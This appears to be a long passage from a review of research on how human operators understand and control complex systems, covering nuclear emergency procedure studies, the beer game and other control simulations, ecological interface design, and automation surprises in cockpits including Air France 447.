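Three of the ten crews in the last emergency had closed the backup valve as a routine step, so they never faced the leak. Across the scenarios, 12 of the 35 attempts, about a third, fell short of a full diagnosis. This total is only a rough guide because the requirements differ between scenarios. A partial diagnosis was often enough for useful action. At least seven of the nine crews with the broken heat exchanger tried to isolate it, though only five had identified it as the source.

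According to Roth and colleagues, the procedures would eventually have led even the crews that misunderstood the situation to protect the core. This is the main achievement of symptom-based procedures. The old event-based procedures could not have offered the same protection to a crew with the wrong diagnosis.

### Three views of what procedures are for

Roth and colleagues set out three ways to interpret the results. The first is that procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so a gap means the procedure needs rewriting. Some of the gaps were easy to fix. The guidelines later gained the missing link to the procedure for leaks into the low-pressure system. One crew also caught a step that wrongly sent crews with no sign of a ruptured tube to the procedure for ruptured tubes, and the plant corrected it.

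The problem of timing is harder to fix. Procedure writers could tell crews to watch for radiation in the auxiliary building throughout the emergency instead of checking once. The procedures already included a page of such standing conditions, but these can also mislead. In the feedwater emergency, one standing condition called for safety injection if the level in the pressurizer fell below 4 percent. Five crews reached that level merely because they were cooling the plant, and one started the injection unnecessarily.

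On the second view, procedures are meant to give an adequate response to every fault rather than the best response to each, and a crew that follows them by rote will prevent serious damage to the core. Crews then don't need to diagnose the fault, and perhaps shouldn't try. This fits the safety argument well, and the crews that wrongly skipped the injection show how trusting one's own explanation can be dangerous. But following the procedures by rote would have let conditions get much worse first. The reactor would have lost a large amount of coolant in the leak scenarios, and at the first plant the reading for the vessel's water level would have fallen below 40 percent after the loss of feedwater. Following the procedures literally could also have trapped crews in loops or made them cut off the feedwater they had just restored. So even if following procedures by rote protects the core, it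 may not end the emergency.

The third view, which Roth and colleagues prefer, is that nuclear plants are too complex for detailed procedures to cover every contingency, so crews will sometimes have to assess the situation and plan a response themselves. They acknowledge that their results don't settle the matter, and they rely partly on real incidents that involved several unforeseen complications. In the runs, crews did use their understanding to interpret ambiguous steps, choose between procedures and catch mistakes, including their own. Three crews, for example, missed a switch to another procedure but noticed within two steps, when they had to confirm an automatic action they knew had not happened.

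### What the study leaves open

The researchers never compared a simple plant with a complicated one, or the same plant before and after it gained equipment, so the results can't show that operators understand less as systems become more complex. The results also can't show how often procedures fail in practice, because the researchers chose emergencies that would expose gaps. No crews had instructions to follow the steps literally, so the researchers couldn't measure how much judgement improved the outcome overall. All the crews knew they were taking part in research on challenging emergencies, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night shift.

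The evidence on teamwork is weaker still. The four worst crews averaged 3.5 out of 7 for communication, against 4.9 for the rest. But all the scores came from one researcher, who had also prepared the transcripts from the videotapes and may have been influenced by knowing how each crew had performed.

Controlled experiments of this kind are difficult because real operators in a full scenario can reach a good outcome by many different paths, which makes their runs hard to compare (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, 2023). The NRC and the University of Central Florida gained more control by testing students on a simplified simulator. However, the experiments left out tasks that require reasoning about the plant, because students lack the knowledge for them, and those tasks make up most of an operator's work in an unanticipated event.

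### Training and computer-based procedures

If the third view is right, crews need practice at diagnosis as well as at following steps. Roth and colleagues recommend exercises in which trainees must distinguish the effects of cooling from those of a leak. They also recommend lessons on the purpose of each step and the links between procedures. Mumaw and colleagues add that trainees should judge their own performance against a model of how an expert would do the task. They were most concerned about severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant's designers allowed for. In these accidents, instruments may be less reliable, stress may be greater and the written guidance may be less detailed.

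The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants* still divides accidents in this way, with emergency operating procedures for preventing damage to the fuel and separate severe accident management guidelines for limiting the harm once serious damage is imminent. The 1994 runs, in all of which the core was intact, showed that crews may need judgement even at the stage covered by the procedures.

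The crews in the study looked ahead, went back to earlier steps and kept other procedures open for reference. Software that showed only the current step would make this harder, so Roth and colleagues wanted computerised procedures to be easy to move around in. They also wanted designers to consider that operators need to know the reasons behind the steps. The NRC now has to review increasingly digital control rooms, and Hughes and colleagues report that much of its guidance for these reviews rests on research from aviation and the military, which may not apply to nuclear plants.

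## Laboratory simulations of complex control, 1980s to 2000s

Simulations small enough for a computer or a tabletop let researchers test whether complexity makes people lose their grasp of a system. Researchers can give everyone the same system, calculate how well someone could have run it, and then change one feature. Accidents cannot provide this test, because a complicated plant that melts down and a simple one that does not will also have different crews, equipment, training and luck. Roth and colleagues came closer by giving many crews the same emergency, but they never varied the plant. The drawback of simulations is that most participants are students with a few hours of practice and little to lose.

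### The mayors of Lohhausen

In 1983 the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues published the best-known early study of this kind. The 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, an invented small town with its own watch factory, simulated using about 2,000 variables. Some towns prospered and others went broke, and the participants' intelligence test scores did little to predict which. The successful mayors tended to ask why things happened and to check what their decisions had done, while the unsuccessful ones often jumped from one problem to the next.

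Dörner later suggested that people protect their belief in their own competence. *The 2 Feedback Loop Axiom* (Love, 2023) quotes him as saying that they do this by overlooking data that contradict their hypotheses, or by acting "ballistically", making a decision and never looking at its effects, so they can go on believing that it worked. A mayor who does this gets no chance to correct a wrong mental model.

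Lohhausen, however, had no simpler version for comparison. All 48 mayors governed the same town, so the study shows how people differed but not how much better the same people would have done with only 200 variables.

### How a delay misleads a sensible person

The most widely used simulation, the beer distribution game, is much smaller. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it to teach management students. Four people run a supply chain in which a retailer orders beer from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each job is easy to describe, and the trouble comes mostly from the time orders and deliveries take.

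The problem appears even with a single shop. Suppose it sells 4 cases a week, keeps 12 in stock, and receives each order three weeks after placing it. In week 1, sales rise permanently to 8 cases a week. The buyer follows the reasonable rule of ordering the number of cases sold that week plus the number needed to bring the stock back to 12.

In week 1 the shop receives 4 cases and sells 8, so the stock drops to 8. The buyer orders 8 cases to replace sales and 4 to fill the gap. In week 2 the delivery is still 4, because the buyer placed that order before sales rose. The stock drops to 4, and the buyer orders 8 cases to replace sales and 8 to fill the gap. But half of that gap is the 4 cases the buyer already ordered in week 1, which have not arrived, and in week 3 the buyer orders them again.

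The table compares this buyer with one who also counts the orders already on their way. A negative stock means customers are waiting.

| Week | Stock, ignoring orders on the way | New order | Stock, counting orders on the way | New order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
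| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The shop was never more than 12 cases short in the first four weeks, but the buyer who ignored the orders on the way ordered 32 extra cases to make up the shortage. When these arrived the shop was overstocked, so the buyer ordered nothing for four weeks, which caused a worse shortage and an even bigger order. The buyer who counted the orders on the way placed one large order in week 1 and had nothing more to adjust after that. The order included 8 cases for sales, 4 for the stock and 8 to raise the number on the way from 8 to 16.

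Both buyers knew from the first week exactly what customers would buy, so a better forecast would not have helped. The rule works when there is no delay. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner. "If the nail sticks out, hit it" works well because each blow takes effect immediately. Someone following "If you are hungry, order a meal" would order another dinner every time the waiter walked past, until the first one came.

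### What the beer game players did

John Sterman of MIT collected records of 48 games over four years, with 192 players in total. The players were company executives and students at MIT's business school. They kept their own accounts by hand, and Sterman kept only the games with no more than small errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The most extreme games had slightly more errors, so the remaining sample probably overstates slightly how well people played.

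Each player paid 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer, and the team with the lowest total cost won a small pot of money. Customers bought 4 cases a week until week 5, when they began to buy 8 a week from then on. Only the retailer saw the increase, and the players were not allowed to talk to each other.

On average, the teams' costs were ten times what they could have been. Sterman set this benchmark by having a computer play with a simple ordering rule, using only the information the players had, and searching for the settings that cost least. The true optimum may be lower still. Weekly customer orders rose by 4 cases, while the factory's weekly orders rose from 4 cases to an average peak of 32. Stocks and backlogs rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks, though nothing outside the supply chain was fluctuating.

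Sterman then estimated how much of the beer on order each player took into account. A value of 1 means the player counted all of it, like the careful buyer above, and 0 means the player ignored every order until it arrived. The average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players were above two-thirds. One factory manager with a value of 0 raised orders from 4 to 50 when the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, and ended up with 69 cases in stock and almost no demand for them. Another factory manager, whose distributor was more erratic, counted everything on order, cut back before the backlog peaked, and reduced the swings in orders.

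After the game, players sketched what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew it rising to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. When Sterman revealed the actual orders, some of them refused to believe him. They had asked for better demand forecasts, which would not have solved their problem. An operator who blames an outside cause likewise has no reason to revise the mental model that is causing the trouble, and more experience may only make the wrong explanation more convincing.

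### Was it misunderstanding or missing information?

The players could not see the customers' orders or talk to each other, which probably made the swings in orders worse, but hidden demand cannot be the whole explanation. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, removed the usual business reasons for such swings and told every player the range and likelihood of customer demand. Orders still swung more the further players were from the customer. Some swings appeared even in a stricter version, where customers bought exactly 4 cases every week and every player knew this in advance.

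*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* judges the players less harshly. It finds that they were not fully rational, because ignoring the orders already on the way raised costs unnecessarily. But given the information they had, their ordering rule kept their own costs low and shifted the expense to their suppliers. If so, part of the failure lies in how the game divides the work. Each player can do a decent job locally while the chain as a whole performs badly, and teaching any one player more about the business would not fix that.

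Researchers also disagree about whether people learn. Sterman thought that experience might teach players little, because they blamed the customers. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, had people play repeatedly and found that they improved significantly with practice. Sterman's players had one game of about 36 weeks, a little under two of the 21-week cycles, which gave them little time to discover a cycle, let alone its cause. An experienced operator is more like a player in a tenth game than a first, but only for problems that recur often enough to practise.

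Sterman doubts that real managers forget what they have on order, but he thinks the same mistake happens in markets where the orders are spread among competitors. Few property developers, for example, know about all the office buildings their competitors have under construction.

### Changing one feature at a time

The beer game shows that people can do badly in a small system with delays, but every team faced the same delays. To test whether a feature of the system causes the difficulty, researchers have to vary it. Diehl (1989) did this in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* with 13 MIT students, nine of whom finished.

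Each student ran a simulated factory for 30 rounds at a time, adjusting production to keep the stock on target while sales drifted at random. In most conditions production also affected sales. At a link strength of +0.6, making 10 extra units added 6 sales, so the stock gained only 4; at −0.6, it cut sales by 6, so the stock gained 16. Depending on the condition, the effect on sales came immediately, two rounds later or four rounds later. The students played all 13 combinations of strength and delay in varying order. Before each one, Diehl told them the strength and delay, so they did not have to discover the link themselves.

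Diehl scored each run by dividing the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means paying twice as much as necessary. This takes care of the objection that some conditions would be more expensive for anybody. Averaged over the three delays, his figures are:

| Strength of the link from production to sales | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| −0.6 | 0.48 |
| −0.3 | 0.59 |
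| 0 | 0.70 |
| +0.3 | 0.62 |
| +0.6 | 0.49 |

The students did worse when their own decisions fed back on them more strongly. The effect was statistically significant for negative links but did not reach the usual 5 percent standard for positive ones. Delay made no detectable difference, with average scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four rounds. This is odd given how much trouble delay causes in the beer game, but nine people may have been too few to show an effect.

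The later *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) varied the same two features and found that longer delays did hurt performance, as did stronger feedback. Other inventory experiments have also found harm from delay. Together, these results suggest that both features make a system harder to control. The evidence for feedback strength is better than one would guess from the attention that delays get.

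This is the nearest thing so far to a controlled test of the claim that complexity weakens people's grasp, but it tests only one kind of complexity. The students did worse because the same few parts of Diehl's factory affected each other more strongly. The factory never gained a component, and the number of its possible states had nothing to do with the result. The change was closer to an increase in Perrow's interactive complexity than in size, which suggests that adding one strong feedback link may weaken an operator's control more than adding fifty independent machines.

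The students kept costs within 50 percent of the optimum in 48 of the 117 runs, and they improved with practice. But in four runs, costs were more than a hundred times the optimum. An average would not show this spread, and in a dangerous plant those four runs would matter most.

Love makes a far stronger claim, that human biology prevents anyone from mentally predicting a system governed by two or more feedback loops. His evidence is a test in which "typically around 100%" of participants predict wrongly, but he does not say how many people took it. Even if he is right, people may still be able to control such systems, since someone who corrects errors promptly may not need to predict much.

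### Trouble with a bathtub

The results of these games may have little to do with complexity. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at an elite business school short tasks on paper about a very simple system, a stock with one inflow and one outflow.

In one task of that type, a bathtub starts with 100 litres of water and drains at 50 litres a minute. The tap supplies 75 litres a minute for four minutes, then 25 litres a minute for the next four. The task is to draw a graph of the amount of water in the tub over time. The tub gains 25 litres a minute for the first four minutes and peaks at 200 litres when the tap is turned down. It then loses 25 litres a minute and ends at 100.

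Many people instead draw a line that follows the flow from the tap, high for four minutes and then suddenly low. The students, who had hardly any training in such systems, understood both stocks and delays poorly, and their age, nationality and previous education made no consistent difference. The task did not require them to manage anything or coordinate with anyone, and it involved no surprises.

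This does not fit well with the idea that people *lose* their grasp as systems grow. If well-educated adults misjudge one bathtub, some of the errors in the beer game, and perhaps in control rooms, come from a weakness that people have with every system, large or small. A complicated system would then give this weakness more chances to do harm, but would not cause it. The crew at Three Mile Island was dealing with a stock of water with one flow in and one flow out, although they also had a misleading gauge.

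Teaching can reduce this weakness, though not complexity. MIT graduate students did better on such tasks after one introductory course in system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback, although a minority still drew the stock in the shape of the flow. Operators who work with tanks every day have presumably learned how stocks and flows relate in tanks, but they may not recognise the same structure in a queue of computer jobs.

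### Running a factory without being able to explain it

All these experiments are based on the assumption that people control a system badly because they understand it badly. The main evidence against this comes from *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984), a study in which people ran a simulated sugar factory.

Each round, the participant chose a number of workers from 1 to 12 (in hundreds) and learned how much sugar the factory had made, also from 1 to 12 (in thousands of tons). The aim was to keep the output at 9. A formula unknown to the participant set the result:

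output = 2 × workers − previous output, plus a random −1, 0 or +1

Someone who always hires 9 units of workers does poorly, though that number looks right. If the previous output was 6, the factory makes about 18 − 6 = 12, then about 18 − 12 = 6, then about 12 again. The best choice is halfway between the target of 9 and the previous output, so after an output of 6 it is 7 or 8.

Across three experiments, practice made people significantly better at running such systems but no better at answering written questions about how the systems worked. Explaining the system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions while making them. This supports Bainbridge's point that theory taught without practice does operators little good. It also means that a questionnaire meant to measure operators' understanding could miss much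 of what makes them competent.

Later work produced similar findings. In their review, Dienes and Berry (1997) describe people who can bring a system to a target and hold it there but cannot tell others how to make the decisions. However, *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) points out that it is difficult to decide whether knowledge counts as explicit. A participant may know something useful that the questionnaire did not cover.

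Berry and Broadbent even found that people who controlled the system better sometimes answered the questions worse. This may be because they saw less of how it behaved. Someone who keeps the output near 9 mostly sees what happens after an 8, a 9 or a 10, while someone who keeps missing also sees what happens after a 2 or a 12, and can answer more questions. Good control of a plant would likewise keep operators away from the situations they need to see to understand it.

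### When the factory changes

A participant can do well in the sugar factory by memorizing a list of twelve lines, one for each possible previous output. For example, the participant would hire 7 or 8 after an output of 6, 9 after a 9, and 10 or 11 after a 12. The list doesn't explain how the factory works, just as the printed list of alarms and buttons that would satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't explain the system it controls.

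If the company buys better machines, the 2 in the formula becomes a 3. The figures here leave out the random part. After an output of 9, the list entry is still 9 units of workers, which gives 27 − 9 = 18, so the factory makes its maximum of 12. After an output of 12, the entry is 10 or 11, which gives at least 30 − 12 = 18, so the output is 12 again. The factory overproduces every round for as long as the participant follows the list. Someone who knew the formula and heard about the new machines would hire 7 units of workers after an output of 12 and get 21 − 12 = 9 at the first attempt.

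A new goal causes a similar problem. If the target changes from 9 to 4, every line of the old list is wrong except by luck, but the formula still gives the answer, which is halfway between 4 and the previous output.

Experiments can test whether people really store something like a list. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey reported in 1995 that success in such tasks depended heavily on remembering particular situations in which a response had worked. If that is typical, control without explicit understanding should survive small disturbances but fail after a change in the system itself. There is less evidence for the second prediction than for the first, but the second agrees with the theorems about artificial agents described earlier, in which good decisions after many kinds of change require a causal model.

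People can abandon a list that stops working. The participant in the altered factory would notice the overproduction within a round or two and could begin to learn a new list by trial and error. Errors in a sugar factory waste some sugar, but in a reactor or an aircraft the first few may cause an accident, so the operator needs to get the new response roughly right before trying it. The experiments therefore do not undermine the argument about improvising in systems where errors do serious harm, but they weaken it considerably where people can safely experiment.

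### Putting the plant's physics on the screen

If operators can't keep an adequate model in their heads, a display might show part of it. Information about how a system works seems to help more than information about results alone. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, which concerns how the parts of a task are related, did best, and those given guidance in advance came second. But the format has to suit the task. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations showed that they had noticed what made the task complex, but they could not cope with it under either of the two formats tested.

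Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, is meant to help operators of industrial plants detect faults that designers did not foresee. A conventional control screen is a map of pipes, pumps and valves, with readings that designers choose for the tasks and faults they expect. Vicente and Rasmussen started from what must always be true of the plant. Water does not vanish, for example, so any fault that loses water must upset the balance between what enters, what leaves and what is stored. A display of that balance can reveal the fault even if nobody foresaw it.

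Designers find out what to display by describing the plant on five levels, which together are called an abstraction hierarchy. In a small example plant, one pump feeds two tanks, A and B, and each tank supplies a customer.

| Level | Description of the two-tank plant |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Supply 50 litres a minute from tank A and 30 from tank B |
| Physical laws | In each tank, water in minus water out equals the change in the amount stored |
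| Processes | Pumping, dividing the flow, storing, releasing |
| Components | One pump, two inlet valves, two tanks, two outlet valves, with their capacities |
| Physical form | Where each component is and what it looks like |

Reading down the table shows how the plant achieves something, and reading up shows why a component is there. If a valve sticks, the operator can go up from the valve to the purpose it served, then down to other equipment that could serve it. For example, Tank B may have spare water, or the pump may have spare capacity. Improvising usually requires this kind of search, but a map of the pipes shows only the bottom of the table.

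Suppose tank A leaks 10 litres a minute and its automatic controller compensates, so that 60 litres a minute flow in, 50 flow out to the customer and the level stays on target. As in the earlier example of a hidden leak, no alarm sounds and the conventional map looks normal. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. A sloping line means that the level should be changing, but the operator can see that it isn't, so 10 litres a minute are unaccounted for. A faulty flow meter would produce the same picture, so the display shows that something is wrong and roughly where, but the operator still has to work out the cause. The display also needs enough meters, and without one on the inlet it wouldn't reveal the leak.

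The aim is to let people see a relationship that they would otherwise have to work out by reasoning, which Rasmussen called knowledge-based behaviour. In 2002 John Hajdukiewicz and Vicente tested the idea on a simulated process with two reservoirs, and reported that displays of this functional information helped people adapt to novelty and change. But a person can learn a process of that size completely, so the result is weak evidence about power stations, where the need is greater.

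### Six crews at a boiling-water reactor

By the 2000s, researchers had reported benefits from ecological displays in many laboratory studies and in one test with professional operators on a full petrochemical simulator, but the nuclear industry had not widely adopted them. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the displays at a realistic scale. In Norway, six licensed crews from a working boiling-water reactor used them on a simulator of their own plant.

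The crews used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a screen. The advanced set kept the same maps and added trend graphs and other graphics chosen by process experts. The ecological set covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six people who ran that side. They had about seven hours of training in the experiment but years of experience with panels similar to the traditional set, which if anything should have favoured that set.

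Each crew went through six scenarios, one for each combination of the three displays and two kinds of event. The plant's procedures could resolve the anticipated events but not the unanticipated ones. Lau and colleagues divided each scenario into two periods. In the five to ten minutes before the first important alarms, the operator could only notice that something was going wrong. In the half hour or so afterwards, the operator had to deal with it. An expert scored what the operators did against a solution that specialists had written beforehand, and the researchers adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators had found the work.

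| | Anticipated event | Unanticipated event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing it before the alarms | Little difference between displays | Clearly better with the ecological displays |
| Dealing with it afterwards | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |

No set of displays was significantly better than the others overall. The ecological displays helped in one of the four situations, the one where conventional displays have least to offer. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. Lau and colleagues attribute it to the designs' different starting points, since only the ecological displays were meant to cover events that nobody had listed.

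They had also expected an advantage in dealing with unanticipated events, but did not find one. This is a serious gap, because an operator has to work out a response as well as notice trouble early. The alarms were identical for all three displays, so once they sounded, everybody may have known that something was wrong, and noticing early no longer helped. Perhaps the operators needed more than seven hours to learn to plan with the new displays. Or working out a response may depend on knowledge that no picture of the plant supplies.

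Each of the twelve averages in the comparison is based on six operators, so one or two unusual performances could have produced or hidden a difference. The expert who scored the operators watched them work and could presumably see which displays they were using. The events were unanticipated only in the sense that the plant's procedures did not cover them, since the researchers had planned them and specialists had written down the right solutions.

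## Airline pilots, flight computers and surprise, from the 1990s

Bainbridge feared that automation would take away the practice through which operators learn a system, and Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots had trouble navigating without their flight computers. Pilots also have to understand the computers themselves. In 1989 the researcher Earl Wiener wrote that the most common questions in highly automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Such questions arise from what researchers call automation surprises, in which automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the operator did not expect.

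### Modes that change without a command

A flight management system plans the route, navigates and steers the aircraft. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the one on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots typed the whole flight plan into a keyboard unit with a small screen that showed one page of data at a time. On a separate panel, they used knobs to set individual targets, such as a heading or an altitude, and buttons to choose a mode.

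A mode is a set of rules that determines which targets the system follows and how it reaches them. In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows the altitudes and speeds in the flight plan that the pilots typed in. In level change mode, it climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. Pilots had at least five ways of changing altitude, each with its own rules.

The same input can have different effects in different modes. In one aircraft of the time, pilots used the same display to enter either a descent angle or a rate of descent, and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same as a rate of 2,500 feet a minute. At 145 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 640 feet a minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend about four times as fast as intended. Acting on a wrong belief about the active mode is called mode confusion.

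Modes can also change without a command from the pilot, either because the aircraft has reached a target or because the system is protecting it. For example, if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the airspeed starts to drop. The system then switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe, and the rate of climb can change dramatically.

Settings in different places also interact. The altitude set on the panel limits the flight plan, so if pilots forget to dial in a lower altitude, the aircraft flies past the point where its programmed descent should begin and slows down, even though the flight plan is correct and nothing has broken.

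In 1990 an Airbus crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. If the pilot had made the same selection a little earlier, the mode would not have changed. The pilot apparently didn't realise how close the aircraft was to that target, and so had no reason to check for a change of mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

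### What pilots knew about their flight computers

Sarter and Woods (of Woods' theorem) asked 887 pilots of 737-300s at one airline to describe times when the flight computer had surprised them and modes they did not understand. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply. The replies are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems occurred than of how common they were.

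The largest group of problems involved vertical navigation. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not work out how the computer calculated its path. Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. In one incident, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

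The airline also had three versions of the software in service during the survey. Each required a different format for some entries, so a method that worked in one aircraft could fail in the next. The computer then displayed "Invalid Entry", which did not help pilots find the right format. Pilots often had this problem when they were short of time, and it contributed to some flights breaking their altitude limits.

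To test pilots' knowledge directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 of them fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control. During quiet parts of the flight, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do next or how they would handle a particular event.

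Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse on the other questions.

| Question or task | Pilots who failed, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Include the essential step for abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 |
| Predict both main mode indications during takeoff | 15 |
| Give the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 |
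| Explain how the system controls speed in the standard programmed descent | 11 |
| Predict what happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 11 |
| Name any way to leave approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 7 |

The missing step in the abandoned takeoff was to disconnect the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, it keeps pushing the throttle levers towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Three of the 16 pilots realised their mistake when the researchers asked about the automatic throttle. One of the four who gave the right answer had only memorised the step as standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it were skipped.

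The researchers also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The display showed this failure only by removing some symbols, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped with some things. Five of the six newcomers forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, and the failed takeoffs and landings were not among them. This fits the idea that operators learn mainly from situations that come up in their work, since a pilot may fly for years without abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.

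The table makes pilots' knowledge look worse than it was overall, because Sarter and Woods chose areas where their earlier work had found problems. Some questions also covered facts that pilots may not need to remember. For example, the display shows when the mode for abandoning a landing is available, even if pilots don't remember the height. The failures with the throttle and approach mode are more worrying, because in a real emergency a pilot would have only seconds to find the right action. The study can't show that pilots' understanding had declined, since nobody gave a similar test to pilots of older aircraft.

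### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012, after a two-year search recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law. In normal law, the computers keep the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning that its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Alternate law does not give this protection.

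The captain had left for a rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, losing speed. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all the speed displays were working and agreed again, but by then the aircraft was on the edge of a stall. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

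Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot called for it, even though the copilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" eleven seconds after the disconnection. The BEA thinks this may be because the event looked different from the version they had practised a few months before. In training, no fault messages had appeared on the cockpit screen. This time there was a series of them, about the automatic thrust and the flight controls, and none identified airspeed as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made the pilots think the main danger was flying too fast.

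The investigators could only infer what the pilots believed. The pilot flying reduced thrust, said "I have the impression we have speed", and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which suggests he thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have believed the aircraft could not stall, which is the case in normal law. If so, this was mode confusion, even though his colleague had read out the change to alternate law.

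The warnings made it harder to correct the mistake. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had become invalid. About half a minute later, the pilot finally made the right correction by lowering the nose, but this made the speeds valid again and the warning immediately came back.

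In the earlier incidents that the BEA studied, other crews who lost their airspeed readings while cruising never used the emergency manoeuvre for it either. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Failing to follow the procedure therefore doesn't explain the accident by itself. The sustained climb made the difference. If the pilots had roughly kept the pitch and thrust they already had, the aircraft would very probably have flown on safely until the readings came back.

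A procedure covered the failure of the probes, and airlines knew of earlier cases, so the event was not strictly unanticipated. But the pilots still had to assess the situation to find the procedure, as nuclear crews did before 1979.

### Emergencies that arrive without an announcement

Airlines regularly test pilots on a standard set of emergencies, and the pilots usually know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether this prepares them for real emergencies. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots familiar emergencies, both as usually presented in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and consistently when the emergencies were presented as in training. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, the pilots took longer to respond, and their responses were less appropriate and varied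 much more from pilot to pilot.

The 2013 study didn't report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They taught 20 airline pilots a standard way to recover from a stall, then put each of them through the same stall twice. The pilots knew one of the stalls was coming. Before the other, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were about to judge some illusions of movement, and an experimenter had just asked them to look away and rate how sick they felt. They rated their surprise on a scale from 0 to 10, giving 1.4 for the stall they expected and 8.4 for the one they didn't.

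| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

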